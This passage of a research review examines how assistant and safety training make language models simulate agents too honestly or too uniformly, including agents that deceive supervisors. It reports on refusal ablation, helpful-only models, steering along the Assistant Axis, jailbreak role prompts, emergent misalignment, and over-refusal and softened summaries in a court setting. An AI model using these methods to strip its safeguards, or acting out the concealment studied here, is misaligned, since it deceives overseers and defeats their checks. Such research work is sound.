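Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), the largest such comparison, used 120 pairs of models to predict more than 10,000 human decisions. The base models predicted people better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1 in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and negotiation. The assistants did better in one-shot textbook games and in the first round of the longer games. The researchers suggest that post-training biases a model towards what a player should do in theory, which predicts people well until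 they start to reward and punish each other for past moves.

Post-training also affected the results in other comparisons of this kind. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training reduced the match with human behaviour across model families and sizes, and more so in newer models. *SimBench* (2025) measured accuracy by the total variation distance between simulated and human answers. Base models tended to be more accurate on questions where people disagreed, and assistants less accurate. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), assistants wrote much less varied stories than their base models, even when prompted to brainstorm first.

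But pretraining also contributes. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that training on instructions could greatly strengthen a model's existing preference for certain metaphors, but couldn't create one. This suggests that post-training amplifies a tendency already in the base model.

Finding which stage of post-training is responsible requires comparing copies of the model saved after each one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, which found that training on example replies preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that more data wouldn't help if raters prefer typical replies, because even a perfect estimate of their preferences would include that bias. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the Olmo 3 model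 through their training and found that the same method had different effects on variety depending on the data used before it.

Sampling is the easiest cause to test because researchers can change the settings without retraining the model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. For some questions, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as another. Raising the temperature makes output more random by dividing the logarithm of such a ratio by the temperature, so at a temperature of 2, a million to one is still a thousand to one. The fault therefore lies in the trained model, not the settings.

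None of these experiments isolates the effect of safety training. That would require comparing a safety-trained model with a helpful-only version of the same model, as with the fictional villains. To separate all the causes, one could train four versions of a model, with preference training, safety training, both or neither, and have each simulate the same people at several temperatures. Changing one factor at a time would also show whether safety training affects the simulations only in moral situations or also reduces harmless differences between people.

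### When less variety means a bigger difference

Homogenization is a loss of difference between agents. A loss of variety among runs of one simulated agent is a separate effect, which can increase or reduce the difference between agents. Suppose the real agent with goal A would correct the report in 60% of runs and the one with goal B in 40%. A simulator that always takes the more likely option would make A correct it every time and B never, so the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 100. If the true rates were 90% and 60%, both simulated agents would always correct it, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to zero.

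Neither error involves the assistant's values, so if two simulated agents act identically in 100 runs each, an observer can't conclude that the assistant persona has leaked. One check is to ask the model for the probability of each action instead of counting runs, because a model may be able to describe a distribution it can't sample from. But the description may also be wrong. In the trust game, Mannekote and colleagues found that models' predictions could differ widely from what they then did.

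More variety is also not always an improvement. Only 17% of the variation in the style of MiniMax-M2-Her's self-introductions came from differences between personas, and the rest came from differences among introductions by the same simulated person. This kind of noise makes a population look diverse, but an observer cannot use it to infer who is speaking or what they want.

### From people to agents with unusual goals

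UserLM-8b worked because there were records of hundreds of thousands of conversations with real users. There is no comparable archive of agents that want good marks from a supervisor, in which each agent's goal is known. Without one, nobody can train a simulator on such agents in the same way, or measure how much two of them should differ. A simulated human population should be as varied as the real one, but two agents with different goals may rightly do the same thing in most situations.

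The advantage of base models may not carry over to agents with unusual goals either. Base models predict people well partly because they learned from text written by people, and that text contains little about such agents. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage could reverse. If assistants are better at predicting players who follow the theoretical solution, they might also be better at predicting an AI agent that pursues its goal methodically and holds no grudges. This is a conjecture, since the experiment included only human decisions, and it would apply only where the assistant's scruples don't interfere with its predictions.

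Training a simulator on real users could make it better at simulating users but worse at simulating a schemer. Real users are vaguer, less patient and quicker to leave than assistants, so training on them moves the simulator in that direction. But an agent hiding a false figure from its supervisor may need to be clear, patient and polite for weeks.

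## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments so far compared what simulated agents did with what they should have done. Researchers can also examine a model's next-word probabilities, or the internal activations that produce them, to see whether the assistant persona stays active while the model speaks as someone else. The evidence is mixed. The assistant's preferences can shape text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing, but a role can also move a model far from the assistant persona.

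### A coin that favours the harmless task

Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the assistant's task. The assistant will calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program that calculates how much poison to release into a city's water to do the most harm if it lands tails. The message stops just before the user reports the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

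Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks the assistant likes with each of five it dislikes, and wrote two prompts for each pair, swapping which task went with heads. Across the 50 prompts, the model gave substantially more probability to the result the assistant would prefer, so a bias toward the word "heads" doesn't explain the effect. The model's base version typically gave each result about 50%.

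Coin tosses make a good test because we know the right answer without needing data from real users. The comparison with the base model shows that the bias came from post-training, but not which part of post-training caused it. This is odd because post-training normally adjusts a model only on the assistant's words. The user's words are only context, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out, so training gives the model no direct signal about what users will say.

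The same work replicated the bias in openly available models. It also estimated the assistant's own preferences between tasks from the model's internal state during the assistant's turn. These estimates helped predict which tasks would bias the coin most in all six post-trained cases it examined, so the bias seems to follow the assistant's preferences from task to task.

In the original example, the odds were 88 to 1 on a coin flip that should have been even. If the same bias divided the odds of a character's harmful act by 88, an act with a probability of 99% would drop to about 53%, but nobody has shown that this happens. A character's goal is evidence for one act over another, whereas nothing in the user's message favours either side of the coin.

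### Luck or character?

Marks and colleagues' three explanations, introduced in the first section, have different consequences for a simulation. The first is that the assistant's traits have leaked into the simulated user, who then reports whichever result the assistant would like. This is a little awkward, because the same user has just asked for help with a mass poisoning. The second, that the model has learned to tell stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer, fits a chance event more naturally.

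The third is that the model itself has preferences like the assistant's. If these were strong, we might expect to see them whenever the model writes, but usually we don't. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if the sentence were part of a data file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem.

The difference between the first two explanations matters in practice for the warehouse observer. If the model steers the story's events, simulated agent B may be willing to forge an invoice, but the supervisor happens to check invoices that day. The observer can prevent this by scripting the events or drawing them at random outside the model. Scripting the events won't help if the assistant's honesty has leaked into agent B itself.

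One could test this by having the model complete the toss in a plain machine log. A log has no character for the assistant's traits to leak into, so a bias there would be evidence for one of the other explanations.

### Persona dominance

A stronger possibility than leakage is *persona dominance*, in which the assistant persona pervades the whole model and the model becomes better at playing the assistant than any other character. The assistant's habits might then appear in unrelated texts, or other characters' language might become simple or incoherent.

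In informal trials with two open models, Qwen 3 32B simulated users much better than Gemma 4 31B. Qwen could continue a user's message in the user's own broken English, though it seemed to tidy the grammar slightly. It also continued a user's message about building a bomb much more readily than it would have given bomb-making instructions as the assistant, but it recast the plan as curiosity. In places, the simulated user began to reason aloud in the style Qwen uses before it answers a question. Gemma mostly failed to produce a user at all, and instead repeated a single word endlessly or switched to the assistant's voice and offered to help.

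This looks like dominance in Gemma and only a mild influence in Qwen, and heavier post-training of Gemma might explain the difference. But the trials consisted of a few samples with no counts, and the two models differ in many other ways. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, takes an incoherent user turn to show only that training has not shaped the model to produce a plausible user, at least in its most likely continuation. Gemma may just lack practice at writing user turns.

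In most simulations, the observer tells the model to play agent B, and the model does so in the assistant's position. Leakage might be stronger there, because post-training directly trained the assistant's habits in that position. It might also be weaker, because developers train assistants to follow instructions to play a role.

### How to measure distance from the assistant

A model represents each word it reads or writes as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which change from one layer to the next. We can treat each list as a point in space. If these points usually fall in one region when the model speaks as the assistant, we should be able to measure how far they move from that region when it plays another role.

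Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their method had five steps:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, with five prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work.
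3. A language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the answers that didn't play it.
4. They averaged the activations over all the words in a role's remaining answers, keeping full and partial role-play apart. The result is a *role vector*.
5. They averaged the activations for the model's default answers to the same questions, and subtracted the average of the fully played roles.

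In symbols, with $\bar h_i$ the vector for role $i$ and $n$ fully played roles, the *Assistant Axis* is

$$a=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar h_i .$$

The further the activations lie along $a$, the more the model resembles its default assistant.

Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so the calculation alone doesn't show that the axis matters. Lu and colleagues found better evidence by using only the role vectors, without the default answers, to find the direction in which the roles differ most. At the middle layer of each model, this direction's similarity to the axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The roles were also arranged along it in nearly the same way in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards, tricksters and ghosts at the other. The default assistant was almost at the extreme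 of the consultants' end.

If leakage were complete, the model would produce the same activations when playing a ghost as when playing the assistant. The roles are spread widely along the axis, which is evidence against complete leakage. But the spread may overstate how far a typical role moves the model, because the researchers discarded answers in which the model failed to take on the role.

The positions of the roles are less encouraging for the warehouse observer, because a purchasing agent has far more in common with a consultant than with a ghost. Lu and colleagues examined 50 roles near the assistant's end, including lawyer and debugger, and found that models typically took on the job but still identified themselves as AI assistants. When told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen gave its name as Qwen. If candidate goals for office agents behave like these roles, leakage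 may be strongest in the simulations where it is hardest to notice.

### Moving a model along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes. When they steered slightly away from the assistant, the models took on roles more fully. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also wrote mystical, theatrical prose under extreme steering.

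Steering towards the assistant had the opposite effect. The researchers used prompts that assign the model a harmful character and then ask a harmful question. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The higher rate with a character is further evidence against complete leakage, although people wrote these prompts specifically to get past a model's training.

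Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, mostly without outright refusals. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended vandalism and cyber attacks before steering, and boycotts and reports to the regulator afterwards. The role in the prompt stayed the same, but the model behaved like the assistant. This is direct evidence that assistant-like activations can *cause* a simulated agent to become milder.

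The same thing happened with *activation capping*, a form of steering that acts only when a model strays too far from the assistant. If $h$ is the model's activation, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ the chosen limit, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

The term $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how assistant-like the activation is. If it falls below the limit, the rule raises it to the limit; otherwise nothing changes. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%, and it did not reduce scores on tests of ability. Under capping, Qwen would still play a broker who helps with insider trading, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused to help.

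Someone running simulations would instead want to limit how assistant-like the model can become. Lu and colleagues note that replacing the minimum in the formula with a maximum would do this, but they developed capping to keep models safe and tested it as a limit on how far the model can move away from the assistant.

### Ordinary work brings the assistant back

Without capping, the insider-trading broker persona started far from the assistant persona. It stayed there when asked about its invented past, but moved back toward the assistant when asked for explanations. After enough explanations, it was within the assistant's usual range. In half the runs, it then refused the next harmful request, which was for help getting a fake passport, though it had consistently answered earlier harmful requests.

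Topic had a similar effect in ordinary conversations with no assigned role. Models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks and moved away from it in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis. It predicted the change from the previous reply much less well, so the model's position seems to depend more on the latest message than on its previous position.

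This could explain why the characters in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues lost their personas fastest when users asked for recipes and travel plans. It also suggests that the leakage weight could vary within one simulation. A simulated purchasing agent may become more assistant-like after comparing three quotes for cardboard boxes, whatever its goal. Agent B may therefore be more honest if an observer places the overstated report directly after a routine task than if the report follows a message about the agent's marks.

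### The axis in base models

This axis seems to exist even before post-training. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B text that the post-trained version had written in its roles, and the main directions of difference between roles were nearly identical in the two versions.

Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of Gemma and of a related Llama model with the axis from the post-trained versions, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models described more speakers who were therapists and consultants and fewer who had a religious purpose, and the speakers described themselves as friendlier and more helpful. The researchers conclude that the assistant mostly inherits its character from helpful people in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

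A model can represent the difference between a consultant and a ghost without behaving like a consultant whenever it plays someone else, so this representation doesn't show that base models leak as much as assistants do. For example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed hardly any bias in the coin results. But a base model isn't neutral. A prompt that describes an agent in an office job may lead it to simulate the same helpful professional, learned from its pretraining text.

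### A direction for the user

The Assistant Axis contrasts the assistant with many roles, while Jeong and colleagues looked for a direction that contrasts it only with the user. They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 topics, and had a model reflect on each conversation twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Because both reflections are about the same conversation, subtracting one from the other should remove the topic and leave the role.

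For conversation $d$, let $h(d,\text{user})$ and $h(d,\text{asst})$ be the activations at the first word of each reflection. The *user role vector* is the average difference over the set of conversations $D$:

$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\big(h(d,\text{user})-h(d,\text{asst})\big).$$

To steer, the researchers added this direction at every word, with a strength α measured as a fraction of the activation's own length.

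Most of their tests used Qwen 3.5 9B. They gave it 100 everyday aims, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and had it write requests to an assistant. The prompt did not include an instruction to write like a user. A judge scored the requests from 1 to 5 for how short and informal they were and how little information they contained. Steering at layer 11 with α = 0.3 raised the average score from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

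Thirty people who rated a sample of the requests also found the steered ones more user-like. But part of the gain may come from requests copying the prompt. As steering got stronger, the requests increasingly repeated the prompt's wording of the aim, and a message that merely restates its instructions can score well for being short without sounding much like a person.

Steering with the vector also changed the model's behavior. The researchers showed the model 735 real conversations, one exchange at a time, and had it predict after each exchange whether the user would now leave. The model predicted a departure in 48% of conversations without steering and 67% with it. But steering hardly improved its judgment of when a user would leave, and even at the best strength it picked the exact moment in only 5.9% of conversations. Every real user had stayed for eight exchanges, so any earlier predicted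 departure was a mistake. At full strength, the model predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first exchange.

### When steering goes too far

Jeong and colleagues then had the model play a confused student in maths tutoring, where they could compare its messages with those of real students. The table shows the share of messages that contained each behaviour.

| | Real students | No steering | Strong steering |
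|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Strong steering brought misunderstandings close to the rate among real students, which is an improvement because an assistant rarely misunderstands. But it also produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes. On average, the steered student exaggerated these behaviours by 17.9 percentage points. About half of that excess comes from clarifying questions, an error that steering failed to correct but didn't cause, since the model asked them twice as often as real students even before steering.

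The steered student resembled real students slightly more overall, scoring 2.73 out of 5 instead of 2.61, but all of the gain was in writing style. Describing the particular student in the prompt raised the score much more, from 2.57 to 3.43 when the model reasoned before answering.

Adding strong steering to a prompt that already described a student's writing style lowered the similarity score from 3.49 to 3.20. A judge also compared four versions of each conversation, from no steering to strong steering, for how clearly they expressed features in the student's profile. The strongly steered version came last in 38% to 39% of comparisons, compared with 25% expected by chance. The vector moved each simulated person away from the user in the profile and toward users in general.

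### One homogenization for another

A single vector represents what many users have in common, so adding it to every simulated user shifts them all in the same direction. For agents with different goals, a moderate shift could increase the differences between them, and a stronger shift could eliminate those differences.

Suppose leakage has made both simulated warehouse agents too honest, so that agent A corrects the overstated report in 95% of runs and agent B in 80%. Suppose we then find a direction in the model's activations that opposes the assistant persona, and steering along it divides the odds of a correction by the same number for both agents. These figures are invented, and real steering may not affect the two agents so evenly.

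| | Agent A corrects the report | Agent B corrects the report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Odds divided by 8 | 70% | 33% | 37 points |
| Odds divided by 100 | 16% | 4% | 12 points |

Both agents behave like the assistant without steering, and at the strongest setting both behave like whatever is at the other end of the steering direction. An observer can't simply choose the strength that makes the agents differ most, because the true difference between them is unknown. Steering also makes the simulation of Agent A inaccurate in a new way, because Agent A now leaves an error that its own goal gives it a reason to correct.

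The mystical characters at the far end of the Assistant Axis are an extreme case of this. Lu and colleagues had asked the model to play economists and debuggers, and steering it far enough along the axis gave all these roles a similar theatrical voice.

A separate direction for each goal might avoid the problem, and Jeong and colleagues suggest looking for directions specific to particular behaviours. But without an archive of real agents whose goals are known, the examples for a candidate goal would probably have to come from the model's own simulations. If those simulations are sanitized, the direction may strengthen a sanitized version of the goal.

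### From activations to actions

Activations might help an observer spot bad simulations even without steering. Across 3,150 tutoring conversations, Jeong and colleagues found that the simulated student resembled the real one more closely when the user direction was more active. The correlation was 0.43 overall but only 0.20 for how the student behaved rather than wrote. The latter accounts for about 4% of the variation, so the activation would be a poor guide to whether any one simulated agent acts correctly.

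Distance from the assistant also doesn't show which goal a model is simulating. In Qwen, the angel and demon roles lie about equally far along the Assistant Axis, but the model gives more harmful answers after playing the demon. Agents A and B could likewise both be far from the assistant and still do the same thing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studies smaller components that move a model between the assistant and role-play. It uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale and doesn't claim the axis is the one true direction of the persona.

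A simulation can also be close to the assistant internally and still be accurate. An agent trying to keep costs low has good reason to correct a false figure, as the assistant would. The real purchasing agent may also be a language model that its developers first trained as an assistant, in which case an accurate simulation should somewhat resemble the assistant internally. We would need to know how much of the assistant remains in the real agent before calling the resemblance leakage.

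These measurements may miss some leakage. Lu and colleagues warn that the persona may not correspond to a single straight direction, and that some of it may be stored in the model's weights without showing up in its activations. None of their three models was among the most capable available, and they turned off Qwen's extended reasoning. The coin-toss measurement is even narrower because it covers the probability of only one word, while an agent that deceives its supervisor has to make many connected choices over weeks.

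A more direct experiment would simulate agents A and B in the same situations and record their activations and actions. Some situations should clearly require different acts for the two goals, such as a choice between a cheaper supplier and one that makes the monthly report look better. If the agents' actions became more alike as their activations moved towards the assistant, and less alike when the researchers moved the activations back, that would connect the assistant persona to the loss of separation. None of the experiments described here did this with assigned goals.

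## Simulating with helpful-only models and models with refusals removed

An observer could start with a model that lacks safety training instead of pushing a model's activations away from the assistant. Such a model should play agents with harmful goals more faithfully, assuming that safety training causes sanitization and that a model can lose this training without changing in other ways that matter. The first assumption is easier to defend than the second. It has some support, since preference training made OLMo 3.1 worse at playing immoral characters, though that training rewarded much besides harmlessness.

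A safety-trained model would probably agree to play the warehouse's agent B, which misleads its supervisor to get good marks. It would be more likely to make B too honest than to refuse the role. Developers have reasons to train honesty into an assistant that are unrelated to preventing harm, such as that a user who asks for last month's savings wants the right number.

### How developers make a helpful-only model

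*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The developers filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data. They then used a reward model, a second network that scores replies, to train the model to answer every query.

A helpful-only model has therefore done more than miss some lessons, because the second step pushes it towards compliance. In the ideal case, as Shapira and colleagues explain, training against a reward turns a starting model $\pi_0$ into

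$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for reply $x$, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. Taking harmlessness out of the reward changes $r$, but it doesn't make $r$ equal for every reply. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) points out that if the starting model already matched human behaviour, any reward that varied between replies would pull it away. The same would be true of a starting model that predicted agent B correctly.

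Harmlessness may also be hard to separate from the rest of the reward. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on examples of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Nearly half of the neurons they linked to one objective were also linked to the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness-only model into a model trained on both objectives pushed that model in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness-only model pushed it in the opposite direction.

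Reward models trained without harmlessness also tended to prefer answers that looked helpful but didn't follow the instructions. When a test paired such an answer with the right one, the helpfulness-only models preferred the right one 23% of the time, well below chance, compared with 65% for the harmlessness-only models. A chat model trained against such a reward could learn to please people with answers that only look good. However, these reward models were tiny by current standards, and Tanwar and Atanasova didn't use them to train a chat model.

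The helpful-only GPT-4o still behaved mostly like an ordinary assistant, except in a few narrow areas. Wang and colleagues asked it 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed a wish to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The model scored 7% because it behaved very badly in those few areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The questions measured its default behaviour, not how well it plays a role, but a simulator that acts like an assistant by default could still make agent B too nice.

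Wang and colleagues also used a helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It still refused requests in some domains, though it was often easier to persuade than the original.

### Removing refusals from a finished model

Researchers who can't repeat a developer's training can modify a model whose weights are public. One method, *refusal ablation*, relies on the finding that refusals in most chat models depend largely on one direction in their activations. Researchers estimate this direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then alter the weights so that the model can no longer use it. Jailbreak prompts, which get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, don't require access to the weights, but they often work by giving the model another role or story, so the observer is no longer simulating the intended agent.

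Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, prefer ablation to further training because it uses no new training examples, which could teach the model new habits. They wanted a model that differed from the original only in its safety training, and someone studying leakage wants much the same thing.

One of the more detailed tests of ablation comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use language models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B before and after ablation. The first three rows of the table come from work on the rulings, and the last two from general benchmarks.

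| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the task | 6.8% | 0% |
| Added a disclaimer | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Omitted or softened details in a summary | 12.3% | 3.7% |
| Complied with harmful requests | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| Truthfulness score | 71.5 | 64.4 |

Ablation also ended refusals on a separate set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions changed by less than one point, but truthfulness fell, which shows that ablation affected more than refusals.

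The third row is the closest to sanitization, because the model did the task but toned down the content. Omissions fell by about two thirds, which is encouraging, but AI judges agreed poorly about what counted as softening, and the two models wrote summaries of different lengths. Wuhrmann and colleagues read some of the summaries themselves and found that the original model sometimes left out important details of the offence that the ablated model kept. The improvement may not carry over to simulated agents, which have to invent a lie and keep it up, because a summary only has to repeat what the ruling contains.

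About two thirds of the disclaimers remained. Adding disclaimers is a habit of the assistant that doesn't depend on refusing. In a simulation, this habit might show up when an agent falsifies a report and then admits it in a footnote.

Measurements inside models also suggest that ablating the refusal direction leaves most of the assistant persona in place. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared the refusal direction with the Assistant Axis from the previous section. Their cosine similarity (0 for unrelated directions) was −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model. Removing the refusal direction from the Llama model would take away only 1.4% (0.118²) of the axis's squared length. However, the paper measured this at only one layer, and nearly unrelated directions can still affect each other later in the network.

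There is also evidence that safety training changes replies that contain no refusal. Yoon and colleagues had a judge compare the original and ablated versions of four models on harmless questions that sound harmful. On two of the three question sets, differences in refusals accounted for only part of the difference in helpfulness. When both versions answered, the judge's preferences depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were. If safety training makes answers vaguer even when the model doesn't refuse, an ablated simulator may give agent B a more specific plan.

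### What stays after the refusals go

None of the available variants removes only sanitization:

| Simulator | What is missing | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Most refusals and the examples that taught them | Eagerness to please, deference, honesty, tidy and complete replies |
| Refusal-ablated model | The internal direction for refusing | Disclaimers, a helpful tone, honesty, cooperation |
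| Base model | All of the assistant's training | Helpful professionals and stock villains from the pretraining text |

Helpful-only training could even make one kind of leakage worse. An agent with something to hide has to leave some questions unanswered, but a model rewarded for answering every query has learned to answer them. If a colleague asks the simulated agent B what it is working towards, the model may have B reveal its goal. No experiment has tested this, but it would be a serious fault in a simulator meant for studying concealment.

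Removing refusals would probably not restore much of the lost variety either. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B answer each of 200 questions ten times, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the assistant's into 3.58. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which gives a model little reason to refuse, so refusals probably explain little of this difference.

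Removing refusals reduces missing data, but the estimate can remain just as biased. In the theory section's example, a simulator refused 80 of the 90 runs in which the agent would falsify a report, and discarding them gave an estimate of 50% instead of 90%. Suppose an ablated simulator completes all 100 runs, but in half of the 80 it used to refuse, the agent has second thoughts and corrects the report. The agent then falsifies the report in 10 + 40 = 50 runs, so the estimate is still 50%. The bias now comes from sanitized runs instead of refusals, so the observer can no longer detect it by looking for missing runs.

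### The comparison nobody has made

One could test whether these models are better simulators by having safety-trained, helpful-only, refusal-ablated and base versions of the same model play the same roles. No published study appears to have done this, either to measure how faithfully the models play a role or how well they keep two goals separate. The villain benchmark, *Too Good to be Bad*, tested only models already trained as assistants.

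*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) does compare base models with safety-trained ones, but it tests what models learn rather than how they play roles. The experiment trained models to satisfy simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. When acting as life coaches, two base models of about seven billion parameters learned to exploit these users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models of about seven billion parameters exploited them little or not at all.

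Eshuijs and colleagues explain that this kind of training can reinforce only what a model already produces occasionally, and safety training makes harmful replies rare. If so, a safety-trained simulator might rarely produce the harmful act that a goal calls for. But the base and chat models differed in all of their post-training, so comparing them can't show that safety training was responsible. The models were also choosing what to tell a user and had not been asked to portray an agent with a harmful goal.

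Their results also show that a job title can strongly affect how models behave. In a similar setting with a general-purpose chatbot, larger models had exploited users more than smaller ones. This pattern disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were therapists. Some professional roles may therefore make models more cautious, whatever goal the observer has assigned.

Yoon and colleagues built a pair of models that would suit the missing comparison much better. They trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 instruction-following examples. They then trained one copy on 20,000 more ordinary instruction examples and the other on 20,000 safety examples in English. The copies' training was otherwise the same, so a difference in how they played agents A and B would come from the safety examples.

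They used the pair to check whether ablation can substitute for never having had safety training. With both methods, they measured how often a judge found the model without safety training more helpful. The results were almost the same in English (57.9% for the matched pair and 57.4% with ablation) but far apart in Chinese (41.5% and 55.6%). Yoon and colleagues think the released model had especially heavy safety training in Chinese. The comparison isn't exact, because the ablated model was four times the size of the matched pair. Still, the gap in Chinese is a reason not to assume that an ablated model behaves like one that never learned to refuse.

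### Overcorrection

A simulator without a bias towards good behaviour may still have a harmful one. If it makes every agent more harmful, agents with different goals will again look alike.

The mixture model from the theory section shows how this could happen. In that model, a simulated agent follows the assistant's default in 60% of runs (a leakage weight of 0.6), and the assistant commits a harmful act 5% of the time. Suppose we keep the same leakage weight but replace the assistant with a model so compliant that it commits the act 95% of the time by default.

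| | True behaviour | Cautious default (5%) | Compliant default (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the act under goal A | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the act under goal B | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Gap between the goals | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Probability of A if the agent commits the act | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Probability of A if it does not | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The gap has not grown. The simulator still ignores the goal in 60% of runs, although an observer might think the leakage has gone because the simulated agents do far more harm. Only the direction of the error has changed. Bad behaviour is weak evidence for goal A with the compliant default, just as good behaviour was weak evidence against it with the cautious one. Removing safety training improves the separation only if it lowers λ by making the simulator follow the goal more often.

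Removing safety training could well help. If that training makes the simulator abandon harmful goals more often than harmless ones, removing it should reduce λ where λ is highest. The invented default of 95% is also far worse than anything the helpful-only GPT-4o showed. But that model's 7% came from questions with no role attached, so it doesn't show how the model would play an agent with a mild goal.

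The risk grows if the observer trains a model on bad behaviour to make it a better villain. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The training on insecure code described in the first section had a similar effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

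Starting with a helpful-only model gave no protection against this. When the models learned by imitating bad answers, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree. When o3-mini instead learned by trial and error, with a reward for bad answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. A model trained this way might play agent A, which only wants low costs, as a thief. These experiments didn't assign the models any roles, so it is unknown how much the malice would affect a simulated agent.

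Training on fictional villains has a similar drawback. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) trained a Llama model on dialogues from a collection of 95 characters, 21 of them villains, and varied the villains' share of the dialogues from none to half. As the share rose, role-play scores improved steadily and safety scores fell. The observer wants better role-play scores, but an average over many characters doesn't show whether the model still played the kind ones as kind.

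### Base models as simulators

A base model avoids much of this problem because it has no assistant training to undo. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed hardly any bias in the coin toss. Shapira and colleagues also found that base models kept their advantage in predicting people when the prompt assigned a role. In bargaining and negotiation games, base models predicted people better than their assistant versions did in 100 of 106 comparisons when the prompt described a selfish player, and 98 of 102 when it described a fair one.

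This is weaker evidence than it looks about how well models simulate goals. Whichever role the prompt gave them, the models were predicting the decisions of the same real people, who had not been chosen for being selfish or fair. The result shows that changing the role doesn't make assistants as good as base models at predicting ordinary players, but it doesn't show that a base model plays a selfish agent well.

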